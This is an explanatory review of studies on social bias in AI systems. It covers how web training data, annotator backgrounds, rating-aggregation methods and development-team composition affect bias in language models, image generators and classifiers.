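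These experiments show that every collection tested has a recognisable slant, but they do not show whether the slant harms anyone. Liu and He note that a collection of furniture pictures would represent the world very badly but contain little social bias. Also, if two collections both showed mostly male doctors, a network could not use the doctors' sex to tell the collections apart. A slant can still make a model less useful. Liu and He found that models did best on the collection they had trained on, and that mixing all six collections studied gave the best average result.

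### From web text to language models

Researchers can check whether social bias in web text reaches a model's answers by comparing the two. Dodge and colleagues gave a model based on T5 thousands of questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to link Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones. In C4, the web text used to train T5, 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% near "Arab". The match suggests a link, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that the text caused the model's bias.

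In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested language models, including GPT-4, for prejudice about dialect without mentioning race. They gave the models texts in African American English and in Standard American English and asked about the writers. The models linked African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time.

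When Hofmann and colleagues asked about Black people directly, the newer models, now several generations old, gave much more favourable descriptions. Developers had trained these models on people's ratings of their answers, which seems to have reduced open prejudice without removing prejudice about dialect. Deas and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good examples of the dialect in training data may reinforce such behaviour, but they did not test this.

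A 2025 study in *Nature* by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men in about 1.4 million online images and videos, across a wide range of occupations and social roles. Language models trained on web text made the same association, although American census data showed no systematic age difference between working men and women. ChatGPT made women younger and less experienced than men in the CVs it wrote, and favoured older men when it rated CVs. A representative sample of the web would contain this distortion, because the web misrepresents the relative ages of working men and women.

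### Hiring decisions that run the other way

Other results do not fit the idea that models simply copy past prejudices. In field experiments, American employers have tended to call back applicants with white-sounding names more often than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues asked five language models to score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similar men but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that such differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

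In the same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made the task more realistic by adding details such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be selective. The models they tested then favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, and interview rates differed by up to 12%. The direction of racial bias can therefore depend on which models researchers test and how they describe the job. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the results may not apply to current products.

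If models only reproduced past hiring decisions, they should not favour Black candidates. This preference may come from the training that follows the web-text stage, when developers show a model examples of good answers and adjust it using human ratings. Those ratings may depend partly on who the raters are. If raters strongly penalise answers that seem prejudiced against women or minorities, the model may learn to favour these groups.

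But web text could also be responsible. It includes company diversity policies and articles condemning discrimination, as well as evidence of discrimination. A description of a company's culture might make the model's answers more like the policies. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give one model the same hiring task before and after its later training.

Biderman and colleagues note that each stage of training could strengthen, preserve or weaken a bias, and cite evidence that biases learned from web text can persist through later training. A model could therefore favour Black candidates when their race is obvious from a CV and still penalise someone who writes in African American English. Both would be unequal treatment based on race or dialect, and adding more representative web text might not fix it.

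### Image generators and bias amplification

*The myth of neutrality in Generative AI*, an article from the Swiss technology institute EPFL, describes how an image generator responded to two similar requests in 2024. For "an American child with a toy", it typically showed a happy, well-dressed child. For "an Iraqi child with a toy", it showed a boy with a broken toy among ruins. Pictures from 2025 were more balanced but still differed in details such as clothing. These are illustrations rather than measurements, and they do not show whether the generator exaggerated a pattern in its training data or only repeated it.

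Bias amplification means that a model's outputs are more lopsided than its training data. Suppose 70% of the engineers in a set of training pictures are men, and a program must predict the sex of an engineer whose face is hidden. It will make the fewest mistakes by always answering "man", which turns 70% into 100%. An image generator can avoid this by drawing men in 70% of its pictures of engineers and women in the other 30%.

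Biderman and colleagues cite experiments by Hall and colleagues, who found that classifiers amplified bias mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than what the classifiers were supposed to identify. Larger and more overconfident classifiers also tended to amplify bias more.

Preethi Seshadri and colleagues found another explanation for much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator. Captions in the training data often mention a person's gender, but researchers usually test a generator with prompts that do not. The following invented numbers show why this matters:

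| Training captions | Pictures of men | Pictures of women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Male engineer" or "female engineer" | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| "Engineer" | 650 | 150 | 81% |
| All captions | 700 | 300 | 70% |

A generator that has learned these captions perfectly will draw men 81% of the time when asked for "an engineer". It seems to amplify the bias by 11 percentage points when compared with all the training pictures, but not when compared with only those whose captions match the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues found that the amplification shrank considerably when they compared prompts with similar training captions.

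This finding changes the explanation of the bias, but a user who asks for an engineer still gets a man four times out of five. It also helps explain why giving women a chosen share of the training pictures does not give them the same share of the output. In the example, adding 400 pictures captioned "female engineer" would make the collection half women, but might hardly change what the generator draws when asked for "an engineer".

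Developers can also change a model's output without changing its training data. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to some users' prompts, according to Biderman and colleagues. This made the pictures more varied but did not change what the model had learned. In 2024, critics faulted Google's Gemini for adding diversity to historical scenes where it was inaccurate.

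### Why few studies can test the cause

Researchers can retrain face-recognition and medical models on different mixes of data, but few outside the largest companies can afford to retrain a large language model or image generator. Even recreating the C4 dataset from its makers' scripts cost thousands of dollars before Dodge and colleagues released a copy. Companies also keep their data secret, so Deas and colleagues could not examine the text used to train GPT-4o or Llama 3.

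Researchers have run some experiments of this kind on smaller models. In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues retrained language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last part of the training text. This reduced the models' bias on a test for gender bias. Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights to compare ways of selecting data. Stranisci and colleagues report that removing toxic text made these models less likely to produce unsafe text but worsened their results on standard tests.

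These experiments are direct evidence that changing web data can change a model's behaviour, but the effects may differ in much larger models. Developers can use small models to predict a large model's average error fairly accurately, but Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers still lack a comparable theory for predicting social bias from training data.

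## Studies of the people who label data and rate model outputs

After a language model has learned from web text, developers adjust it using the judgements of annotators, people paid to label data or rate a model's answers. Many simpler systems, such as filters for abusive posts, learn directly from annotators' labels. If annotators disagree with a system's users, the system may learn a standard those users don't share. A common proposal is to recruit annotators from more varied backgrounds, but the effect depends on how far background predicts people's judgements and how developers combine those judgements.

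### From judgements to a training signal

To train an abuse filter, a developer typically shows each post to several annotators and records the majority's answer as the label. For chatbots, the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare or score answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. The chatbot then writes new answers, and training adjusts its weights so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

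Suppose five annotators read a post that uses a nickname for somebody. Three think the nickname is friendly, but two recognise it as an insult to their ethnic group. Majority voting gives the post the label "not an insult", the same label it would get if all five had found it harmless.

A representative pool of annotators would not solve this problem. Suppose only members of the insulted group recognise the nickname, and the developer picks five annotators at random for each post.

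| Group's share of the annotators | Chance that at least three of five see the insult |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |

If the group makes up a tenth of the population, a representative pool would label the post an insult less than 1% of the time. Asking more people about each post would make that label even rarer, because the share of votes for it would be closer to 10%. A pool split evenly between two groups would label the post an insult only half the time.

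### How much judgements differ between groups

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words. The annotators also answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard set that measures racist attitudes.

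Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Women's ratings of racism were 0.34 standard deviations higher than men's. Racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation in ratings of racism, and gender for about 3%. Black annotators found the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, averaging 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.59.

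In one study, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Conservatives gave posts in the dialect higher ratings for offensiveness and racism, while the annotators' race again made no significant difference. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore not stop a company's filter from penalising the dialect.

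Differences between countries may be larger. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected 16,299 judgements from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. The volunteers judged whether 300 kinds of behaviour were acceptable and whether 300 statements were hate speech. The researchers averaged each group's answers and compared them with the labels in existing datasets. On the behaviour questions, the correlation with the existing labels was 0.76 for people who grew up in English-speaking countries and 0.45 for people who grew up in Latin America. It was 0.73 for white volunteers and 0.61 for Black volunteers. GPT-4's answers also matched people from English-speaking countries (0.74) better than people from Latin America (0.47).

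These gaps are hard to interpret because the groups differed greatly in size. People from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per behaviour, while people from Latin America gave about one. An average of 28 ratings has less random variation than a single rating, so it will correlate better with the labels even if individuals in both groups agree with the labels equally. Suppose half the variation in single ratings is random, which roughly fits the level of agreement among the English-speaking volunteers. A true correlation of 0.77 would then appear as 0.76 with 28 ratings and 0.54 with one. The gap between white and Black volunteers could have the same cause, since white volunteers gave nearly seven times as many ratings.

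Group size does not fully explain the correlations, however. People from the countries that Santy and colleagues class as Confucian gave fewer than two ratings per behaviour, but their correlation was still 0.75.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares newer language models with annotators in content-moderation datasets. When the researchers built each model's profile from three datasets and compared it with annotators from a fourth, the models were consistently least like men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most like women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When they built the profiles from the fourth dataset instead and compared them with the same annotators, the closest groups varied from model to model.

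People also differ in which chatbots they like. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. But the rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

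Kirk and colleagues then simulated a panel choosing one model for everybody. In the American sample, a panel of 100 men tended to choose models that suited other people less well than the models a representative panel chose. A panel of 100 white people chose models that the population as a whole liked slightly more, but that non-white people liked less. Panels of 10 or 20 people tended to choose worse models than large panels did.

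When American participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they preferred it at most 45% of the time, versus 25% if they had chosen at random. A representative panel can therefore find a better compromise, but not a model that everyone prefers.

Demographic groups hardly differ on some questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two possible actions in a range of situations. All demographic groups were about equally likely to choose actions that showed a given personality trait. This result averages over many situations, so groups could still have disagreed about particular ones.

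### Group averages and individual annotators

A real difference between groups may not help predict what one person will do. Suppose 70% of women and 60% of men would call a certain comment toxic. In a study of 500 women and 500 men, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But knowing an annotator's gender would not help someone guess that annotator's answer, because the best guess is "toxic" for both women and men. That guess would be right 65% of the time overall. Assuming that individuals behave like their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

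Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much annotators' demographics help a model predict their labels when it has already learned from their past labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators and trained a model with a separate final layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. For women, the model scored 62.2 without the shared layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups, on a 100-point scale that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight. None of the differences was significant for any group.

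This leaves open whether demographics help when a developer has no past labels for a person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined this using 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an ID number for the person.

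Demographics improved the model's predictions for people whose other labels it had already seen, but the identification number improved those predictions much more. Demographics added almost nothing for new people. The improvement from demographics came mainly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. The model was using that combination to identify the person rather than learning how similar people tend to judge.

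Other studies found demographics more useful for predicting ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that giving language models one to three facts about an annotator's background improved agreement with human toxicity ratings for four of the five models tested. For sentiment ratings, the gains were weak and inconsistent, and two models always got worse.

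Differences in the texts being rated may explain some of the conflict between these findings. An annotator's background seems to matter most when a text concerns their own group, as when gay annotators judge homophobic comments. Most comments in a general collection aren't about a given annotator's group, so a large effect on the ratings of a few comments could be too diluted to show up in the average. The evidence therefore gives little reason to assume that one Black or female annotator speaks for all Black people or women, but it doesn't show that developers can safely leave a group out.

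### Classifiers trained on different groups' judgements

If annotators' backgrounds affect their labels, a model trained on one group's labels might serve that group best. Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Whose Preferences?* with judgements about fairness. They chose 1,500 pairs of comments on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The comments were often toxic, and those in each pair were similar except for the group they mentioned. The researchers recruited 1,000 annotators, who each judged for 20 pairs whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other.

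People's own opinions differed clearly by education and politics. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 21% lower for people who had finished only high school than for people with a bachelor's degree. For example, if 30% of the graduates accepted it, about 25% of the high-school group would. The odds were 19% lower for political independents than for Democrats. Men and women hardly differed, and the difference between white and non-white annotators was not significant.

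The researchers then combined these judgements with an older dataset and trained a separate classifier on each group's labels. The table shows how accurately the classifiers predicted each group's judgements, counting "unfair" and "not unfair" equally, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judgements to predict | Trained on the same group | Trained on the contrasting group | Trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
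| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% | 63.4% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Non-white people | 55.6% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| White people | 66.5% | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| People under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| People aged 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% | 66.0% |

Only white people and people under 38 got better predictions from their own group's classifier than from the contrasting group's. Agis Lerner and colleagues suggest that the groups' datasets may have differed in size and internal disagreement, but they did not establish the cause.

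The classifiers also learned from guesses about what "the average American" would think, not from the annotators' own opinions. The older dataset mostly contained such guesses, so the researchers used them throughout. Annotators from different groups were therefore trying to describe the same imaginary person, which may be why labels from one group often helped predict another's. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether a group's own values carry over into a model.

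In a further experiment, the researchers combined the classifiers for different groups by vote. The combined classifier was significantly more accurate than the single classifier trained on everyone for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly less accurate for none. The researchers attribute the improvement to giving each group equal weight. But combining several models often improves accuracy anyway, and a vote among classifiers trained on random groups would have shown how much of the gain came from combining models.

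### Alternatives to a single label

A developer can record the distribution of annotators' answers instead of a single answer. In the nickname example, the model would learn that 40% of annotators saw an insult. This preserves the minority's view, but someone still has to decide whether to hide posts that 40% of people find insulting. Majority voting also involves that choice, because it sets the threshold at 50%.

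Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed another approach, called jury learning, in 2022. Their model predicts how individual annotators would rate a new post. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), it bases each prediction on the text and the annotator's identity and demographic group. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, and the model combines the jurors' predicted votes. A jury drawn from the insulted group would hide the post with the nickname, while a representative jury would probably leave it up. People can then criticize the choice of jurors, but that choice can still decide the outcome.

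Developers can also change who gives the ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected safety ratings of AI-generated images from 23 to 25 people in each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. This balanced design makes it easier to study small groups, but it gives their members more influence on an overall average than a representative sample would.

The right pool of annotators depends on why the developer wants their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes. If annotators apply the designers' standards on a larger scale, they don't need to represent anybody. If they provide evidence that the designers lack, such as which words hurt people, the pool should include people who have that knowledge. If they have a right to help decide how the system behaves, it matters much more that they represent the public fairly.

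### Varied raters in language-model training

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of raters affects language models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Raters' scores differed on 85% of the answers. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, so if half the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would.

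The researchers then used DPO to train seven models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, using the same number of ratings from each group being compared. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were 4.9 points higher when models were trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and 4.6 points higher when they were trained on white people's ratings rather than Black people's.

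The method of combining ratings had a larger effect on toxicity than the raters' gender did:

| How the researchers combined ratings | Fall in toxicity score (points) |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 |
| Averaged the ratings | 22.9 |
| Took the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Picked one rater's answer | 14.6 |
| Used only unanimous ratings | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, but that is unlikely to be the main reason it did better, because averaging gives only one rating per answer and did almost as well. The amount of data may well explain the poor result for unanimous ratings, since raters disagreed about most of the answers, leaving fewer examples to train on.

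Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave all these scores. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, but if groups disagree about what counts as emotionally aware, two experts cannot determine which group is right. Black raters had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness than white raters had. The models trained on Black raters' ratings may have learned a different idea of emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini may have given them lower scores for it.

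## Experiments, interviews and observational studies of development teams

People who ask for diverse teams usually have developers in mind, because developers choose the training data, the label and the threshold, while annotators only rate what developers give them. Workforce statistics show who builds AI systems, but not whether other people would build different ones.

### A field experiment with 400 engineers

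In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this directly by asking about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience.

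The data came from a survey of adult skills by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which includes a standardised numeracy test. The engineers trained their programs on a sample of this data and predicted scores for 20,000 other people, whose real scores the researchers knew. A test score is less open to prejudice than a manager's opinion, so label bias was probably a smaller problem here than in most hiring data.

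The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Unrepresentative sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Unrepresentative sample | The reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples |

The researchers also varied the rewards for accurate predictions within each group. To test for sex discrimination, they gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender and compared the predictions.

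Besides leaving women out, the unrepresentative sample may have made women look worse at maths than they are. The trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes it as a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. If half of women score 40 and half score 60, their true average is 50. In a sample with every low scorer but only a third of the high scorers, women would average 45, and a model trained on it would tend to underestimate them by five points. Leaving out women at random would not have this effect. This may help explain why the choice of sample mattered so much here, when Ceccon and colleagues could remove 80% of a group's examples without much effect on the gap.

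Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Engineers with the representative sample wrote less biased programs, and about a third of this improvement came from greater effort. They worked longer hours than the other engineers and responded more to the rewards. According to the researchers, this is because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good. A company that improves its data may therefore also get better work from its staff, which makes it harder to divide the blame for a biased system between the data and the developers.

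The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less variable rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

The researchers found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by female or minority engineers, or by engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test about gender and careers. But engineers from the same demographic group, especially men, tended to make similar errors. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

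VentureBeat first reported that white men had done worst, then corrected its headline and text because it had misinterpreted the findings. The researchers had found that men's errors resembled each other, not that they were larger.

Although the study found no difference between groups, it could have missed a real one. About 29% of the engineers, or around 116, were women. With that many, a simple comparison would usually detect a difference from men of about 0.3 standard deviations in average bias, but could easily miss a smaller one. Only about 5% of the engineers, or around 20, were Black or Latino, so a difference between them and the others would have to be about twice as large to be detected. The four-page public summary does not give the size of the differences or their margins of error.

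The experiment also covered only one task, and the engineers could not discuss the problem with colleagues, collect better data or suggest predicting something else. The students averaged only 1.2 years of work experience, although 31% of those on the course had already worked as software engineers for a well-known company.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

The result about similar errors suggests one way in which a mixed team could help. Suppose two engineers each train a model to predict women's maths scores, and both models underestimate women by b points on average because they share the same poor data. Each model's errors also vary around that average from one woman to the next, with variance v. The correlation between the two models' varying errors is r, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. If the engineers average their predictions, the mean squared error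 is:

b² + v(1 + r)/2

The first term is b² because the average of two predictions that are both b points too low is also b points too low. The second term is the variance of the average of the two models' varying errors, which is (v + v + 2rv)/4. With n models, the second term becomes v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The table shows the mean squared error when b is 2 and v is 16.

| | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.4 |
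|---|---|---|
| One model | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Average of two models | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Average of ten models | 17.1 | 11.4 |

Lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the error of two averaged models from 18.4 to 15.2. But the average still underestimates women's scores by two points, however many models the engineers include. If the same models predict men's scores correctly on average, a more varied team would make the system more accurate without changing how far it underestimates women relative to men.

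Averaging would reduce the bias if some models underestimated women and others overestimated them. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that men and women differed in bias, so their results give little reason to expect this from mixing the two groups. Averaging can also be less accurate than using the better model alone if the other model is much worse. For example, if two models' errors are unrelated and have variances of 16 and 64, the error of their average has a variance of 20, so the team would do better to use only the first model. This problem did not arise in the experiment because the men's and women's predictions were equally accurate.

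How much a company could gain also depends on how mixed its workforce already is. The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' study were 71% male, 52% East Asian, 28% white and 15% Indian, which the researchers describe as slightly more diverse than American software engineers overall. If a company with this workforce paired engineers at random, half the pairs would be two men, compared with a quarter if half the workforce were women. Cowgill and colleagues' figures are from 2020 and West and colleagues' company figures are from 2019, so both are too old to show who builds today's leading models.

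The formula is a reason to use varied models, and a varied staff is only one way to get them. A company could also make its models' errors less similar without hiring anyone, for example by having one engineer train several models with different methods.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Advocates of diverse teams often cite a theorem that Hong and Page (2004) published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The theorem concerns functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and search for solutions. Hong and Page distinguish this from identity diversity, such as differences in race, gender and age.

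The theorem assumes that problem solvers have a single best solution to find and never move to a worse one. It also assumes that:

- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on the result.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page concluded that a group chosen at random from a large enough pool of solvers will do better than an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. They reasoned that the best individuals in a large pool tend to be alike, so they all get stuck in the same places.

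They also ran a simulation with 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had a list of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tried the steps in turn, moved whenever one led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. Members of a group took turns until nobody could improve on the result. These are the average values that the groups reached over 50 trials:

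| Group size and longest step allowed | Best individuals | Random individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, 12 points | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 solvers, 12 points | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 solvers, 20 points | 93.5 | 96.1 |

Solvers in the random groups were only slightly less able than the best solvers. In one typical run, the best solver working alone scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3. An employer choosing between skilled and unskilled engineers would face a much larger difference.

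The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem needs the extra assumption that no two solutions are equally good. Without that assumption, a group can keep moving between equally good solutions and never reach the best one.

Thompson explains why the corrected theorem is trivial by imagining six solvers, one for each face of a die. A random group of 50, chosen by 50 throws, will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. In 10,000 throws, the best solver will almost certainly come up more than 50 times, so the "best 50" are all copies of that solver. Under the theorem's assumptions, 50 copies do no better than one, and one solver sometimes fails. The random group therefore does better because it contains the best solver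 and all the others. Since an employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, Thompson concludes that the theorem has no implications for hiring.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation but disputed the explanation. Groups chosen for maximum diversity on Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random group. Thompson therefore attributes the result to randomness, which often improves computer algorithms.

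But another kind of variety, in the step lengths available to a group, probably does explain the result. In the two example groups that Thompson prints, the ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths between them, while the ten random solvers use 19. A group stops only when none of its steps leads to a higher value, so a group with more step lengths has fewer places to get stuck. Hong and Page's measure can miss this variety because it compares lists position by position, so 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 count as completely different although they contain the same steps.

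*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates and analyses Hong and Page's models. It similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models do not provide reliable evidence of when it does.

Even if the theorem applied to real teams, it would not show that demographic diversity reduces bias. A company would also need to know that its staff's backgrounds affect how they solve problems. Hong and Page warn that groups with varied identities often have more conflict, worse communication and less trust. Their model also gives each solution a single value, so a solution with a higher value could still treat some people worse.

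### Men's and women's views of fairness

Developers also have to decide what a system should aim for, and there is evidence that men and women differ on this. Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, surveyed 163 people recruited through social media and email, and 87 students in two computer-science classes. The students answered before and after an hour-long lecture and discussion on fairness. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean stronger agreement.

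| Statement | Social media: men, women | Students before class: men, women | Students after class: men, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that recommends courses should use gender if this makes it more accurate but steers women away from science | 2.9, 1.7 | 2.1, 1.4 | 2.5, 1.6 |
| A program that predicts crime should remove racial disparities even if this makes it less accurate | 3.9, 5.0 | 4.4, 5.3 | 4.4, 5.0 |
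| Courts should use computer programs instead of judges to predict crime | 4.2, 3.7 | 3.6, 2.8 | 4.6, 3.9 |

Men and women differed statistically significantly on course recommendations in both samples and in a separate online survey of 573 people, where men averaged 3.0 and women 2.5. They differed significantly on racial disparities in the social media sample and before the class, but not after it. They did not differ significantly on whether companies should be allowed to keep criminal-justice algorithms secret, or on whether COMPAS was unfair.

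Pierson concludes that designers should be more representative of the public, because otherwise their choices may not match what the public wants. But greater representation would probably have only a modest effect on a team's decisions. On the question about racial disparities, a team with the average views of the social media sample would score 4.1 if it were 20% women and 4.5 if it were half women.

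Training can affect opinions as much as gender does. Before the class, men were 0.8 points more favourable than women to using programs instead of judges. The class made men more favourable by one point and women by 1.1 points. A company might therefore influence its developers' views of fairness as much by choosing who trains them as by choosing whom to hire, at least in the short term. Pierson did not check whether the students' new opinions lasted, and the samples were too small to compare racial groups.

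### What developers report about their own teams

In interviews, developers describe diversity as much more helpful than Cowgill found it to be. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people working on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects involved sign-language translation, models for an oil and gas company, language models for education, and facial recognition for a cosmetics company.

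Participants said that diverse teams were better at spotting bias, understanding users and anticipating discrimination. They also said that such teams made fairer decisions, brought more kinds of expertise to difficult problems and acted as a safeguard throughout a project. The most convincing accounts describe specific changes. One participant said that having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked", and another said that a deaf colleague led the team to reconsider how people would interact with the product. A third described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, because standard models did not represent them.

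These accounts show how a colleague's knowledge can reach a product, but not how often it does. De Souza Santos and colleagues did not compare diverse teams with uniform ones or measure whether the finished systems had smaller gaps between groups. Testing the products with deaf people or people with vitiligo might have led the teams to make the same changes.

Participants may have exaggerated the benefits too. They were not anonymous to the interviewers, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have given socially acceptable answers. None mentioned conflict between colleagues, although other studies of diverse software teams have found it. Sixteen of the 25 were men and 20 were white, so many were praising the contributions of people from other groups. The paper's account of the interviews is also inconsistent, because it reports less than five hours of recordings, while 25 interviews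 of even the shortest reported length, 23 minutes, would take more than nine hours. The longest reported length was 42 minutes.

A company may not fix a problem even after someone notices it. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. The practitioners knew about fairness, but their companies often put accuracy, deadlines and missing features ahead of it. The practitioners also described vague definitions of fairness and inconsistent testing.

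Developers may also judge fairness by how they work, without checking the results. *Assessing Perceived Fairness from Machine Learning Developer's Perspective* (Mishra and Khazanchi, 2023) reports on focus groups with nine developers at three large American companies. The participants thought of fairness mainly in terms of process, such as how they collected data and met business requirements. Nine people cannot represent the profession, but this view is risky because, as Cowgill's engineers show, an engineer could follow every step of a sensible process and still produce biased predictions from an unrepresentative sample.

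### Which problems teams choose

A team's make-up may affect what it decides to build more than how fairly it completes a task set by someone else. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) used software to analyse the text of American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. They found that patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than patents from all-male teams, and that this difference held across research areas and over several decades.

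The 35% is a relative increase. If 10% of all-male teams' patents focused on women's health, the figure for all-female teams would be 13.5%. Even a small difference amounts to many inventions over 441,504 patents. In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning estimates that equal representation of men and women among inventors would have led to about 6,500 more inventions focused on women's health, an increase of 12%.

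The study does not prove that adding women to a team changes its choices. Women who care about women's health may seek out laboratories that already study it, and funders or managers may steer women towards such work. However, women choosing different specialities does not fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared within narrow fields such as atrial flutter, a heart-rhythm disorder. The estimate of 6,500 missing inventions assumes that additional women inventors would have chosen subjects in the same way as existing ones.

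The same could happen in AI. A company with more women among its developers might be quicker to build a tool for diagnosing endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Women would benefit from having the tool sooner, even if its accuracy did not depend on who built it. An audit of error rates would miss this benefit because it can only cover products that already exist.

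### Language models and their creators' politics

Language models from different countries and companies also differ, possibly because developers pass on their own views. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model was then shown its own description in a new conversation and asked how positive or negative the writer seemed to be about the person. The researchers avoided asking for political opinions directly because models often answer such questions inconsistently.

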